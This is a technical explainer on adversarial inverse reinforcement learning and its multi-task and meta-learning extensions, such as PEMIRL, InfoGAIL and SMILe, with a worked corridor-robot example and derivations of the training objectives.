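# Meta-learning and multi-task extensions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

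## What is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, and why do mixed demonstrations defeat it?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) infers a reward function, a numerical score for how well things are going, from recordings of an expert who acts as if to maximise it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for recordings that all show one task. Real collections usually cover several tasks. A set of taxi trips has many destinations, and a set of robot demonstrations usually mixes several jobs. Since 2018, researchers have extended AIRL to such mixtures, mostly by making the reward depend on an additional variable that represents the task.

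Inferring an expert's reward is useful when the surroundings change. Behaviour depends on both the expert's goal and the surroundings, and only the goal carries over to new ones. Where nothing changes, copying the expert's actions is simpler and often works just as well. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a city that shuts a train line. Commuters will re-route according to how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, so a planner needs to know those preferences, and not just the old routes, to predict the new ones.

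### One robot in a corridor

A robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor of seven cells, numbered −3 to 3. Its *state* s is the cell it occupies, and its *actions* a are left, right and stay. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state s′ from the current state and action. Here, the robot moves one cell in the chosen direction unless a wall stops it. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* r(s) is 1 for every step the robot spends in cell 3 and 0 for every step elsewhere. A reward is multiplied by the *discount* γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 three steps away is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 now.

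Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes an expert's *demonstrations* and looks for the reward behind them. Demonstrations, also called trajectories and written τ, are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions. In the corridor, a good demonstration is cell 0, right, cell 1, right, cell 2, right, cell 3, stay, stay.

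As stated, the problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every demonstration optimal, and a reward of either 1 or 50 in cell 3 also makes this one optimal.

### Maximum entropy: a likelihood with an awkward denominator

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with part of this ambiguity by treating the expert as noisy. Among all the distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrations on average, they chose the most random one, the one with maximum entropy. It makes a trajectory exponentially more probable the more reward it collects:

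p(τ) = (1/Z) · p(s₀) · ∏ p(s′|s,a) · exp(Σ r(s))

The product over p(s′|s,a) accounts for the dynamics, and Z, the *partition function*, is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible trajectories sum to 1. In the corridor, a run that reaches cell 3 one step late collects one unit less reward and is therefore about 2.7 times less probable than one that arrives on time. Slow runs by an expert are thus unlikely under this model but not impossible, which makes it suitable for human data.

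IRL now becomes maximum likelihood estimation, where we choose the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. Up to terms that do not involve the reward, the log-likelihood of a demonstration is its total reward minus log Z. Each gradient step raises the reward of what the expert does and lowers the reward of what the current model would do. These two changes cancel when the model behaves like the expert on average.

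Z can be hard to compute because it sums over every trajectory. Over 20 steps, the corridor robot has 3²⁰ action sequences, about 3.5 billion. Dynamic programming gets the same sum from 140 numbers by working backwards from the last step and storing one number per cell per step. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a model of more than 300,000 road segments around Pittsburgh to the trips of 25 taxi drivers, though they restricted the sum to reasonably good paths to save time. But the backward recursion needs a finite list of states and known dynamics. A robot arm with continuous joint angles and unknown friction has neither, so nobody can evaluate Z for it exactly.

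One can still estimate Z by sampling trajectories from a second, trained distribution and weighting each by exp(reward) divided by the probability of drawing it. The estimate is poor whenever the sampler misses trajectories with high reward, so the sampler has to improve alongside the reward. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* that alternately training the reward and the sampler is equivalent to training a particular generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces samples and a discriminator classifies samples as real or generated. For the equivalence to hold, the discriminator must receive the generator's own probability for each sample as an input, whereas an ordinary discriminator would have to learn it.

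### The AIRL discriminator and its training loop

The 2016 construction classified whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, learning was very poor, since estimates over whole trajectories have high variance. Their fix was to classify single steps:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. The policy's action probability π(a|s) is a known input, so the discriminator can adjust only f, the learned reward signal. Training repeats four steps.

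1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train D by logistic regression to separate the expert's steps from the policy's steps. This changes f.
3. Score every step of the policy with log D − log(1−D).
4. Improve the policy on those scores with any reinforcement learning algorithm, then go back to step 1.

The score in step 3 looks arbitrary until one writes it out. D and 1−D share a denominator. So log D is f minus the log of that denominator, log(1−D) is log π minus the same thing, and the difference is

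log D − log(1−D) = f − log π

The average of −log π over the policy's own behaviour is the policy's entropy, so step 4 maximises expected reward f plus entropy. The optimal policy for this objective produces trajectories in the proportions that the maximum-entropy model assigns to them, which makes it the sampler required to estimate Z. Fu and colleagues also show that the discriminator's gradient in step 2 matches the gradient of the likelihood if the policy is already optimal for the current f. In practice it never quite is, because each round improves the policy only a little, so the algorithm only approximates the derivation.

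If training reaches that ideal, the policy matches the expert and D is ½ everywhere. The formula for D then forces exp f to equal the expert's action probability, so f = log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy. In the corridor, f at cell 0 is close to zero for "right" and strongly negative for "left", so it favors moving right but does not separately identify cell 3 as the goal. This f works as a training signal for imitation, but it only restates what the expert did and does not explain what the expert was trying to achieve.

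### Shaping, and why AIRL splits the reward in two

The two readings differ because of *shaping*, which adds hints to a reward, such as small bonuses for progress, without changing which behaviour is best. The safe form, potential-based shaping, takes any function h of the state and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward of each step. Suppose h is the cell number and γ = 0.9. Moving from cell 0 to cell 1 then adds 0.9 to the reward, and moving straight back subtracts 1, which is discounted by one step to 0.9, so the round trip adds nothing. Because these terms cancel along any path, the best policies stay the same, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999. We therefore cannot tell a shaped reward from an unshaped one using demonstrations alone.

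This matters once the dynamics change. Suppose an IRL algorithm has absorbed the hints above into a reward for states and actions, which rewards pressing "right" in a given cell regardless of where the robot ends up. If a technician then swaps the two motor wires, "right" moves the robot left. When the robot optimises the stored reward again, it drives to the left wall and stays there pressing "right" for 1.2 units a step, because standing in the goal cell would give it at most 0.7. The hints would still have cancelled if they had depended on the cell the robot actually reached, but the stored reward fixed their values under the old dynamics.

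AIRL's answer is to give the shaping a place of its own:

f(s,s′) = r(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The reward term r depends only on the current state, so it cannot reward a button press. The potential h can absorb the hints. After training, one discards h and trains a new policy on r in the new environment. If the wires are swapped, a policy trained with a reward of 1 for being in cell 3 still learns to go there. Fu and colleagues call such a reward *disentangled*, meaning that it yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in question. The learned r equals the true reward up to a constant under conditions that include deterministic dynamics and a true reward that depends only on the state.

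Their 2017 experiments support this. In a maze whose wall moved after training, only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Rewards that could depend on actions favoured the old path, which the wall now blocked. In a harder test, they trained on a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the intact ant. The learned reward therefore transferred, but performed well below the true one. The state-only restriction also lowered performance when the environment stayed the same. On the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840.

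### Two goals, one reward

All of this assumes that the demonstrations share one reward. Suppose instead that half of the corridor's experts head for cell 3, the other half head for cell −3, and we pool their recordings.

The simplest reward model is a single weight times the cell number. With this model, the left-going and right-going demonstrations cancel in the average, so the likelihood peaks at a weight of zero. The inferred reward is then zero in every cell, so the robot wanders.

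A more flexible model, with a free reward value for each cell, fits the pooled data about as well as a single reward can. It puts high reward at both ends, and the resulting policy turns left half the time and right half the time, then continues to the wall. This reward is still wrong for either task, since a robot that should go right fails on half its attempts. Changing the environment makes this worse. If the left goal moves one cell closer, a planner that strictly maximises this reward goes left every time, even when the task is to go right.

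AIRL's training signal does not reveal the fault. The policy reproduces the mixture step by step, so D settles at ½, just as it does after a success. The fault shows only in the likelihood, where every demonstration gets half the probability it would have if the model were given the goal. The loss is exactly one bit, which is the information about whether the goal is left or right. A shared reward cannot recover this information, because experts of both kinds start from the same cell 0.

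Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, found the same failure in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a close relative of AIRL that learns a policy but no reusable reward. Their experts drew three distinct circle-like paths on a plane. GAIL learned to draw circles but did not separate the three kinds, and they write that it "tries to learn an average policy". Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, express the pooled policy as an average of each intention's policy, weighted by how common the intention is.

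The clearest early evidence for rewards themselves comes from Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their experiment used a 9 × 9 grid containing gold and silver, with three reward functions: A gave reward only for silver, B only for gold, and A+B for both. A single reward fitted to the pooled demonstrations did well on A+B but never reached a positive total on A or B, even in the best of five runs. A method that was told which task each demonstration came from, and assumed only that the rewards were similar, found a near-optimal policy after two demonstrations of the target task. The comparison somewhat disadvantages pooling, because the pool held 1,000 demonstrations from each of the other two tasks and at most 100 from the target. The experiment also used the exact, tabular form of maximum-entropy IRL.

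AIRL itself may do worse than average. When Gleave and Habryka ran it on simulated robots, it performed poorly even on single tasks with ample data, apparently because those tasks had several quite different optimal behaviours. They suspected a problem similar to mode collapse, in which an adversarial generator produces only one kind of sample. In the corridor, the robot would always go left.

The averaging problem arises when the state omits whatever distinguishes the tasks. If a sign at cell 0 showed each expert where to go, and the state included the sign, one shared reward would be enough. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) reports something similar for ships in the Arctic.

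### Putting the task into the model

The natural fix is to make the reward depend on the goal, which is a *latent variable*, meaning a quantity that influences the data but was not recorded. Writing the goal as m gives a reward r(s,m), with one value of m for left and another for right. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) added such a context variable to AIRL, with goal positions in a navigation task as its first example. In this formulation, all tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics, and only the reward and the expert's policy depend on m.

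*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) distinguishes *multi-task learning*, which trains one model jointly on several fixed tasks, from *meta-learning*, which uses the training tasks as practice for learning new ones quickly. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of robot tasks, scores multi-task methods on the tasks they trained on and meta-learning methods on tasks held back from training. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a multi-task agent has access to a true description of its task, while a meta-learning agent must identify the task for itself. In the corridor, a multi-task method would learn rewards for the goals −3 and 3 together. A meta-learning method would practise on several goals, then watch one demonstration that ends in cell 1 and produce a reward for that goal.

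Authors do not use these terms consistently. Hausman and colleagues classify their method as multi-task IRL although their demonstrations carry no task labels, and others would call that setting *multi-intention* IRL. Methods are better classified by whether each demonstration has a task label and whether the intention can change within a trajectory.

Inferring rewards is much easier when each demonstration is labeled with the task or agent it came from. Gleave and Habryka assumed such labels, and so do Tran and colleagues in 2026, whose data record which agent made each move. In the latter setting, each agent has its own reward but all agents share the same dynamics, and the problem is to use data from all the agents to help learn each one's reward while keeping the rewards distinct. Platforms with user accounts collect such labels automatically.

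Without labels, the learner must also work out which demonstrations belong together. Yu and colleagues do this with a latent variable held constant through each trajectory, and Li and colleagues use a similar code for policies. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) defines the discrete version, in which each trajectory comes from the optimal policy for one of several rewards, and the learner must infer both the rewards and how many there are. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also gives each trajectory a single hidden intention, and its network has one part shared by all the rewards and another specific to each.

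Sometimes even one trajectory mixes goals. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, point to a mouse in a labyrinth that alternates between looking for water and going home, and to a robot arm that reaches, grasps and places within a single recording. A variable that stays constant for the whole trajectory reproduces the averaging problem on a smaller scale, since one reward must again cover several goals. The model needs a variable, written c, that can change at each step. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, extended AIRL in this direction for a long task with unmarked sub-tasks.

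In *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023) use both a task variable, which stays fixed for the whole episode, and a skill variable, which the policy chooses anew at every step. Their method needs no labels for either. They contrast it with a 2022 method by Gao and colleagues, which also discovers skills without labels but requires demonstrations already sorted by task.

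| | Intention fixed for the trajectory | Intention can change within the trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| **Task labels** | Gleave and Habryka; Tran and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
| **No task labels** | Yu and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Mone and colleagues | Sheng and colleagues; Chen and colleagues (2023) |

The 2022 option-aware method does not fit in the table because it deals with a single task. Hausman and colleagues' method does not fit either, because they shuffled the individual steps of their demonstrations before training, leaving no trajectories over which an intention could persist.

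## How can a reward be conditioned on a task inferred from one demonstration?

In 2019, Yu and colleagues proposed a method for this called Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning (PEMIRL). Its reward network takes the task variable m as an extra input, and a second network estimates m from a demonstration. Both networks learn from one collection of demonstrations that are not sorted by task. After that, a single demonstration of a new task is enough to select a reward for it, with no further training of the reward network.

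The approach is still in use. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) cites PEMIRL as an example of context-based IRL, in contrast to methods that learn a good starting point for the reward network and adapt it with a gradient step. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) applies the same objective to very large populations of interacting agents. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a closely related objective for industrial processes with several operating modes.

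### The learning problem

PEMIRL assumes that each demonstration comes about in two steps. Chance selects a task m from a distribution p(m), and an expert in that task then produces the trajectory τ. The collection as a whole therefore follows the mixture

p_E(τ) = ∫ p(m) · p_E(τ|m) dm

In the corridor with a goal at each end, p(m) gives each goal probability ½, so the integral is the average of the left-going and right-going experts' distributions.

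The learner receives unlabeled trajectories from this mixture. Yu and colleagues assume no knowledge of p(m), the m behind any demonstration, or the dynamics, whereas Li and colleagues' InfoGAIL requires the distribution of its latent code in advance. The learner does need an environment in which to run its policy. All tasks share the same starting distribution and dynamics, but the 2023 hierarchical method of Chen and colleagues lets both vary with the task too.

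Given one demonstration of a new task m′, the learner infers a value m̂. It succeeds if the learned reward f(s,a,m̂) has the same optimal policies as the true reward r(s,a,m′). Because only the policies are compared, m̂ need not match the experimenter's label for the task. The learner may use 0.8 for "left", provided that 0.8 always leads to a reward for going left.

### Three networks and one shared variable

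- The *inference model* q(m|τ) takes a whole demonstration and returns a probability distribution over m.
- The *reward signal* f(s,a,m) scores an action in a state, given the task.
- The *policy* π(a|s,m) gives the probability of each action in a state, given the task.

The last two combine into AIRL's discriminator, which now also depends on m:

D(s,a,m) = exp f(s,a,m) / (exp f(s,a,m) + π(a|s,m))

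The theory allows f to be any function of its inputs. In the appendix, where Yu and colleagues describe their implementation, f has the two-part form that Fu and colleagues introduced:

f(s,s′,m) = r(s,m) + γh(s′,m) − h(s,m)

In a deterministic environment, the state and action determine the next state s′, so this is still a function of s, a and m. Both parts receive m. The potential h needs it because the useful hints grow towards the right when the goal is cell 3 and towards the left when the goal is cell −3, and a potential that ignored m could not supply both. Because m stays fixed for a whole trajectory, the h terms cancel along a path as they do in ordinary AIRL.

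The networks are small, with two layers each. The inference model has 128 hidden units, the policy has 64 and each part of the reward has 32.

### Why the model can ignore the task

A network can ignore an extra input. Suppose q ignores the demonstration and sets m by a coin flip. The discriminator then receives the experts' steps with an m that carries no information about which way an expert is going. For either value of m, the best available reward is the pooled one from the previous section, and D again settles at ½ as if training had succeeded.

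The same problem was already known in image generation. In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) trained an image generator on handwritten digits, gave it a code with ten equally likely values, and trained a separate network to recover the code from the image. With an ordinary adversarial loss, the images contained little information about the code. When they added a term that rewarded recoverability, the information quickly reached its maximum of about 2.30 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.) Li and colleagues applied this remedy to imitation learning a year later.

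PEMIRL adopts InfoGAIL's information term but uses it to train the reward rather than the policy. In InfoGAIL, the term makes the agent's behavior depend on the code. That would not be enough for PEMIRL, which discards the old policy at meta-test and trains a new one on the reward. Any dependence on m that existed only in the old policy would be lost, so the reward itself has to vary with m.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Yu and colleagues' paper doubted that the information term was necessary. The reviewer argued that if the discriminator uses m, the policy must too, or the discriminator will be able to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. This argument holds if q is already informative. Right-going expert steps would then be labelled "right", and a policy that ignored the label would be easy to detect. But the argument does not explain how q becomes informative, since the discriminator's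 loss never updates q in PEMIRL's algorithm. The reviewer saw this gap and suggested passing the discriminator's gradients back through q, which would turn the model into something like an autoencoder for trajectories. The published ablation only removes the information term, without testing the reviewer's design, and the learned reward then failed in a changed maze.

### From mutual information to a trainable objective

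The maximum-entropy model from the previous section carries over with m added. For a given task, the reward network with parameters θ defines a distribution over trajectories:

p_θ(τ|m) = (1/Z(m)) · p(s₀) · ∏ p(s′|s,a) · exp(Σ f(s,a,m))

If the reward really depends on m, trajectories from this distribution reveal m. Mutual information measures how much they reveal on average:

I(m;τ) = E[log p_θ(m|τ) − log p(m)]

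The expectation is over m drawn from p(m) and then τ drawn from p_θ(τ|m). The posterior p_θ(m|τ) is the probability of the task given the trajectory. If observing the trajectory never changes the probability of the task, the two logarithms are equal and I is zero.

High mutual information is not enough, because a robot could reveal its task by shuffling left and right in a pattern that no expert showed. Yu and colleagues therefore maximise mutual information subject to two matching conditions. Both use the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

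- The reward must explain the experts: E[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_θ(τ|m))] = 0.
- The inference model must be correct: E[KL(p_θ(m|τ) ‖ q(m|τ))] = 0.

When the reward explains the experts' behavior in every task, the experts' trajectories and the model's have the same posterior over the task variable m. A q that matches this posterior on the model's trajectories therefore also matches it on the experts'. Since m is known for the model's trajectories, q can be learned without task labels on the demonstrations.

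To turn the constrained problem into a single loss, Yu and colleagues add the two divergences to −I with multipliers α and β, and minimise

−I(m;τ) + α · E[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_θ(τ|m))] + β · E[KL(p_θ(m|τ) ‖ q(m|τ))]

Nobody can compute the true posterior p_θ(m|τ), and it appears in both the first and the last term. With β = 1 it cancels:

−I = E[log p(m) − log p_θ(m|τ)]

E[KL(p_θ(m|τ) ‖ q(m|τ))] = E[log p_θ(m|τ) − log q(m|τ)]

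The sum of these is E[log p(m)] − E[log q(m|τ)]. If p(m) is part of the problem and does not change, E[log p(m)] is a constant and can go. With α = 1 as well, what remains is to maximise

−E[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_θ(τ|m))] + E[log q(m|τ)]

The first part is the maximum-likelihood objective of ordinary IRL, applied to each task separately, which AIRL approximates by training a discriminator against a policy. The second part is the *mutual-information term*, which Yu and colleagues write as L_info. Computing it requires only the average log-probability that q assigns to the m that generated each trajectory.

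Fixing the multipliers α and β simplifies the method, but it turns the two conditions into penalties that the optimiser can trade against information. A full Lagrangian method would instead adjust α and β until both conditions held. *The Information Autoencoding Family* (2018), the source of this formulation of the objective and constraints, compared the two approaches in autoencoders. Whatever settings each used, the Lagrangian version gave either better mutual information or better-satisfied constraints than the fixed-weight model.

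### The information term with two tasks

The two corridor goals each have probability ½, so the uncertainty about m before any observation is log 2 = 0.693 nats. The table gives, for each of three rewards, the mutual information and the highest E[log q] any inference model could reach.

| What the reward leads the robot to do | I(m;τ) | Best E[log q(m∣τ)] |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore m and go either way | 0 | −0.693 |
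| Head for the goal given by m on 9 runs in 10 | 0.368 | −0.325 |
| Always head for the goal given by m | 0.693 | 0 |

If the robot ignores m, its run carries no information about the task. The best q then assigns ½ to each goal, which gives log ½ = −0.693. If the robot always follows m, the end of the run identifies the task, so the best q assigns it probability 1, which gives log 1 = 0. In every row the two figures differ by 0.693, the initial uncertainty, so raising the second raises the first by the same amount.

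This holds for the best possible q. Any worse q underestimates the mutual information, as Chen and colleagues showed for InfoGAN. Suppose the robot ignores m, but q assigns probability 0.9 to whichever goal the robot reached. On half of the runs m is the other goal, so the average of log q is −1.204. Adding 0.693 gives an estimate of −0.511 nats, although the true mutual information is 0. The shortfall is exactly the KL divergence in the condition on q.

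### Lemma 1: where the trajectories come from

The objective requires trajectories from p_θ(τ|m), which can't be sampled directly because the constant Z(m) is unknown. Yu and colleagues prove in their first lemma that the policy's trajectories can be used instead. These follow p_θ(τ|m) exactly if the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is optimal for the AIRL score log D − log(1−D). For each fixed m, this is the single-task AIRL result that a policy maximising reward plus entropy samples trajectories in proportion to exp(reward).

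The restriction to deterministic dynamics matters because it affects the value of an action, as Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Under p_θ, the value of what follows is log E[exp V(s′)], where V(s′) is the value of the next state. For an agent that maximises reward plus entropy, it is E[V(s′)]. The two expressions agree when there is only one possible next state, but can differ otherwise.

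When outcomes depend on chance, p_θ can differ greatly from the behaviour of a reward-maximising agent. Suppose a robot can take a safe route to a state worth 7, or a gamble that leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. The reward-maximising agent values the gamble at 5 and prefers the safe route. Under p_θ, the gamble is worth log(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁰), about 9.3, so p_θ favours it. Because p_θ also weights each outcome by exp(reward), almost all of its gambles reach the state worth 10. No policy could achieve that success rate, because the robot does not control the outcome of the gamble. Levine describes the result as risk-seeking behaviour, based on the assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics.

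PEMIRL inherits this limit from AIRL. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists deterministic dynamics among the assumptions of AIRL and similar methods. PEMIRL still worked in a maze with slightly noisy movement, but the lemma does not cover that case.

### Lemma 2: a gradient for the reward

Training the inference model q requires only the policy's trajectories. One runs the policy with a known m and adjusts q to assign that m a higher probability. This is ordinary supervised learning, and no one has to label the trajectories because m is already known.

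The reward is harder to train. In the information term

L_info = E[log q(m|τ)], with τ drawn from p_θ(τ|m)

the reward parameters θ appear only in the distribution that generates τ. Suppose we replace p_θ with the policy, as Lemma 1 seems to allow, and then differentiate. The average of log q over a batch of recorded runs does not contain θ at all, so its derivative is zero and the reward learns nothing. The policy's samples give the correct *value* of the expectation at the current θ, but not how the value would change if θ changed.

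Yu and colleagues therefore differentiate first and substitute afterwards. Changing θ alters L_info by changing the probability of each trajectory, so the gradient is

∂L_info/∂θ = E[log q(m|τ) · ∂ log p_θ(τ|m)/∂θ]

As in single-task IRL, log p_θ is the total reward minus log Z(m), up to terms without θ. The derivative of log Z(m) is the average derivative of the total reward over all the model's trajectories. This gives the second lemma:

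∂L_info/∂θ = E[log q(m|τ) · (Σ ∂f/∂θ − E_τ′[Σ ∂f/∂θ])]

Here τ′ is another trajectory for the same m. The expression now makes the dependence on θ explicit, and the remaining expectations only need to be evaluated at the current θ, so samples from the policy can replace samples from p_θ. The estimate is unbiased if the policy is optimal, but the policy is never quite optimal during training.

Put simply, the gradient raises the reward of trajectories from which q recovers m better than average, and lowers the reward of the others. In the corridor, suppose m is "right" but the policy still goes each way half the time. Suppose also that q can already separate the two kinds of run, and assigns "right" a probability of 0.9 after a right-going run and 0.1 after a left-going one. A right-going run spends three steps in cell 3 and a left-going run spends none, for an average of 1.5. If θ is the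 reward for cell 3 when m is "right", the gradient is

½ · log 0.9 · (3 − 1.5) + ½ · log 0.1 · (0 − 1.5) ≈ 1.65

The gradient for cell 3 is positive, so the reward there goes up. The same calculation for cell −3 gives −1.65. After enough steps, the reward for "right" favours only the right-hand goal. If q assigned ½ to both goals after every run, the gradient would be zero. The information term can therefore help the reward distinguish the goals only if q already distinguishes them.

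### Meta-training

Meta-training repeats the following steps until the networks stop changing much.

1. Draw two batches of demonstrations, with no labels.
2. For each demonstration in the first batch, sample a context m from q(m|τ).
3. Run the policy π(a|s,m) with each sampled m. Keep m fixed during the run and store it with every recorded step.
4. Update q to raise log q(m|τ) on these runs.
5. Update the reward with the gradient from Lemma 2, on the same runs.
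6. Sample a context from q for each demonstration in the second batch. Train the discriminator to separate these expert steps from the policy's steps, which updates the reward again.
7. Improve the policy on the discriminator's scores, then return to step 1. Yu and colleagues use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy.

Step 2 removes the need to know p(m). The demonstrations are drawn from the task mixture, so the contexts inferred from them should follow p(m) once q is accurate.

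Reimplementations of step 7 should train the policy on log D − log(1−D), as Lemma 1 requires, although the paper's pseudocode uses log D alone. Only the difference reduces to f − log π, and without that score the policy's runs can no longer be used as samples from p_θ.

### Meta-test

A new task needs much less work.

1. Record one demonstration of it.
2. Sample a context m̂ from q(m|τ).
3. Hold the reward f(s,a,m̂) fixed and train a fresh policy on it with TRPO, in whatever environment the robot now faces.

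In their experiments, Yu and colleagues then scored the new policy with the true reward, which the learner never receives. It is also possible to skip the new training and run the old policy π(a|s,m̂) with the inferred context. This worked well when the environment stayed the same but failed when it changed. New policies trained on the learned reward did much better in the changed environment.

Fu and colleagues discard h before they transfer a reward, but PEMIRL's pseudocode trains the new policy on f, which still contains h. If h is a true potential, the optimal policy is the same with or without it.

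The reward and the policy at meta-test both depend on m̂, and no later step corrects m̂ if it is wrong. Suppose the training tasks included goals at cells 1 and 3, and the new recording stops just as the robot enters cell 1, so that both goals fit. A good q spreads its probability over the two, but the algorithm draws a single m̂ and trains the policy on the reward for that goal. A longer recording or a second demonstration would show which goal is correct. *Does Latent Context Help?*, a study of Arctic shipping, infers each ship's context from three voyages.

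### What keeps the context informative in practice

The derivation dropped E[log p(m)] as a constant, which is correct if p(m) is fixed. In step 2 of meta-training, however, the contexts come from q, so q also determines how varied they are. If q returns "right" for every demonstration, it predicts m perfectly on every run, and E[log q] reaches 0, as it does for a model that separates the goals. The pooled reward reproduces the pooled corridor demonstrations, so the adversarial part is also at its optimum. This collapsed model has mutual information of 0 instead of 0.693, but it scores as well as the correct one because only the dropped term differs between them. InfoGAN avoids this problem by drawing its codes from a distribution chosen in advance.

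The incentive is stronger when m is continuous, because log q is then a log density and grows without limit as q concentrates on a single point.

PEMIRL's initialisation is therefore important, although the paper describes it in an appendix. Yu and colleagues initialise q from an imitation learner, which infers m from a demonstration and then trains a policy, given m, to reproduce that demonstration. The policy could not accurately reproduce both a left-going and a right-going demonstration from the same value of m, so q has to distinguish them. Adversarial training then starts with an informative q, which the gradient in Lemma 2 also requires, and a policy with random weights.

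Three other measures help training. A small imitation loss, with weight 0.01, raises the probability that the policy assigns to the experts' actions, and Yu and colleagues found that it speeds up policy training. The discriminator's negative examples include policy runs from the previous 20 iterations, as in Fu and colleagues' work, so that the discriminator does not overfit to the latest runs. The information term has a weight of 0.1 in the loss. Chen and colleagues likewise used a smaller weight for continuous codes in InfoGAN, to keep the term on the same scale as the adversarial loss.

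The weight of 0.1 corresponds to setting α = 10 and β = 1, then dividing the whole loss by 10, so it puts ten times more emphasis on explaining the experts than the original derivation did. Yu and colleagues describe it as a change to β, but this does not quite follow from their objective, because the unknown posterior cancels only when β = 1.

These aids were not enough when the shipping researchers ran the original code on the Arctic data in 2026. The variance of the inference model collapsed during training, and the learned rewards drifted to magnitudes of around 1,000. One run briefly had an infinite discriminator loss, though none counted as diverged by the end. The collapse would be expected if q can improve its score by narrowing, but the study did not test for a cause. The setting was also hard for this code, which its developers wrote for continuous control rather than moves between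 cells on a map.

The researchers' own reimplementation was unstable as well, and they blame the information term. Its gradient for the reward involves a sum over the whole trajectory, and such a sum can grow without bound. Lemma 2 thus brings back the kind of trajectory-level estimate that AIRL had dropped for its high variance. The researchers' remedy has six parts:

- limit the summed reward to between −10 and 10;
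- standardise the information term's learning signal within each batch;
- cap the gradients of the discriminator and the inference model;
- train the policy on f directly, without squashing it into the range from 0 to 1;
- leave q unchanged for the first 10 iterations;
- reduce the weight of the information term to 0.01.

The last change has a drawback, because it cuts the weight of the term that makes the reward depend on m to a tenth of what Yu and colleagues used. In one synthetic test with two built-in styles of navigation, restoring the weight to 0.1 slightly improved the model's predictions.

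## Can a task-conditioned discriminator do the job without a separate reward term?

PEMIRL needs its unstable information term because its reward has to encode the task. A learner that only has to behave correctly in a new task can avoid the term by conditioning the policy and the discriminator on the task, training them against each other, and returning only the policy. This works well when the demonstration of the new task comes from the environment in which the policy will run. Researchers disagree about whether it is enough when the environment changes afterwards, and about why adversarial IRL works.

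### InfoGAIL: a code for the policy only

InfoGAIL (Li et al., 2017) draws a code m at random, holds it fixed for a run and gives it to the policy π(a|s,m) but not to the discriminator D(s,a). The discriminator's score therefore only pushes the runs as a whole towards the experts' pooled behaviour, and the information term has to separate the styles. In the corridor, D rates steps left and right from cell 0 as equally expert-like, whichever goal the code stands for. The discriminator thus contains no separate reward for going right, and InfoGAIL returns only a policy.

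InfoGAIL learned to sort and reproduce driving styles in a racing simulator, where experts overtook another car on either the left or the right and the training data did not include the side. Its inference network, which looks at one moment of driving at a time, assigned 81.9% of the experts' steps to the correct side. K-means clustering reached 55.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and an image classifier trained on the true labels reached 90.8%. GAIL, which has no information term, produced a car that overtook on the right and then swerved left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which checks single steps and so cannot detect that no expert drove the whole manoeuvre that way.

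### SMILe: matching behaviour in a given context

Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019), in *SMILe*, gave the task to both networks and aimed at tasks outside the training set. Their objective concerns the *state-action distribution* ρ(s,a), the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. The five-step corridor demonstration (right, right, right, stay, stay) puts ⅕ on pressing right in each of cells 0, 1 and 2, and ⅖ on staying in cell 3. Given a context C, which in their experiments is one or more demonstrations, the policy should minimise

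E[KL(ρ_π(s,a|C) ‖ ρ_E(s,a|C))]

where ρ_π is the policy's distribution and ρ_E the expert's. If the context fits two tasks equally well, ρ_E is an equal mixture of the two experts' distributions. No reward function appears in the objective.

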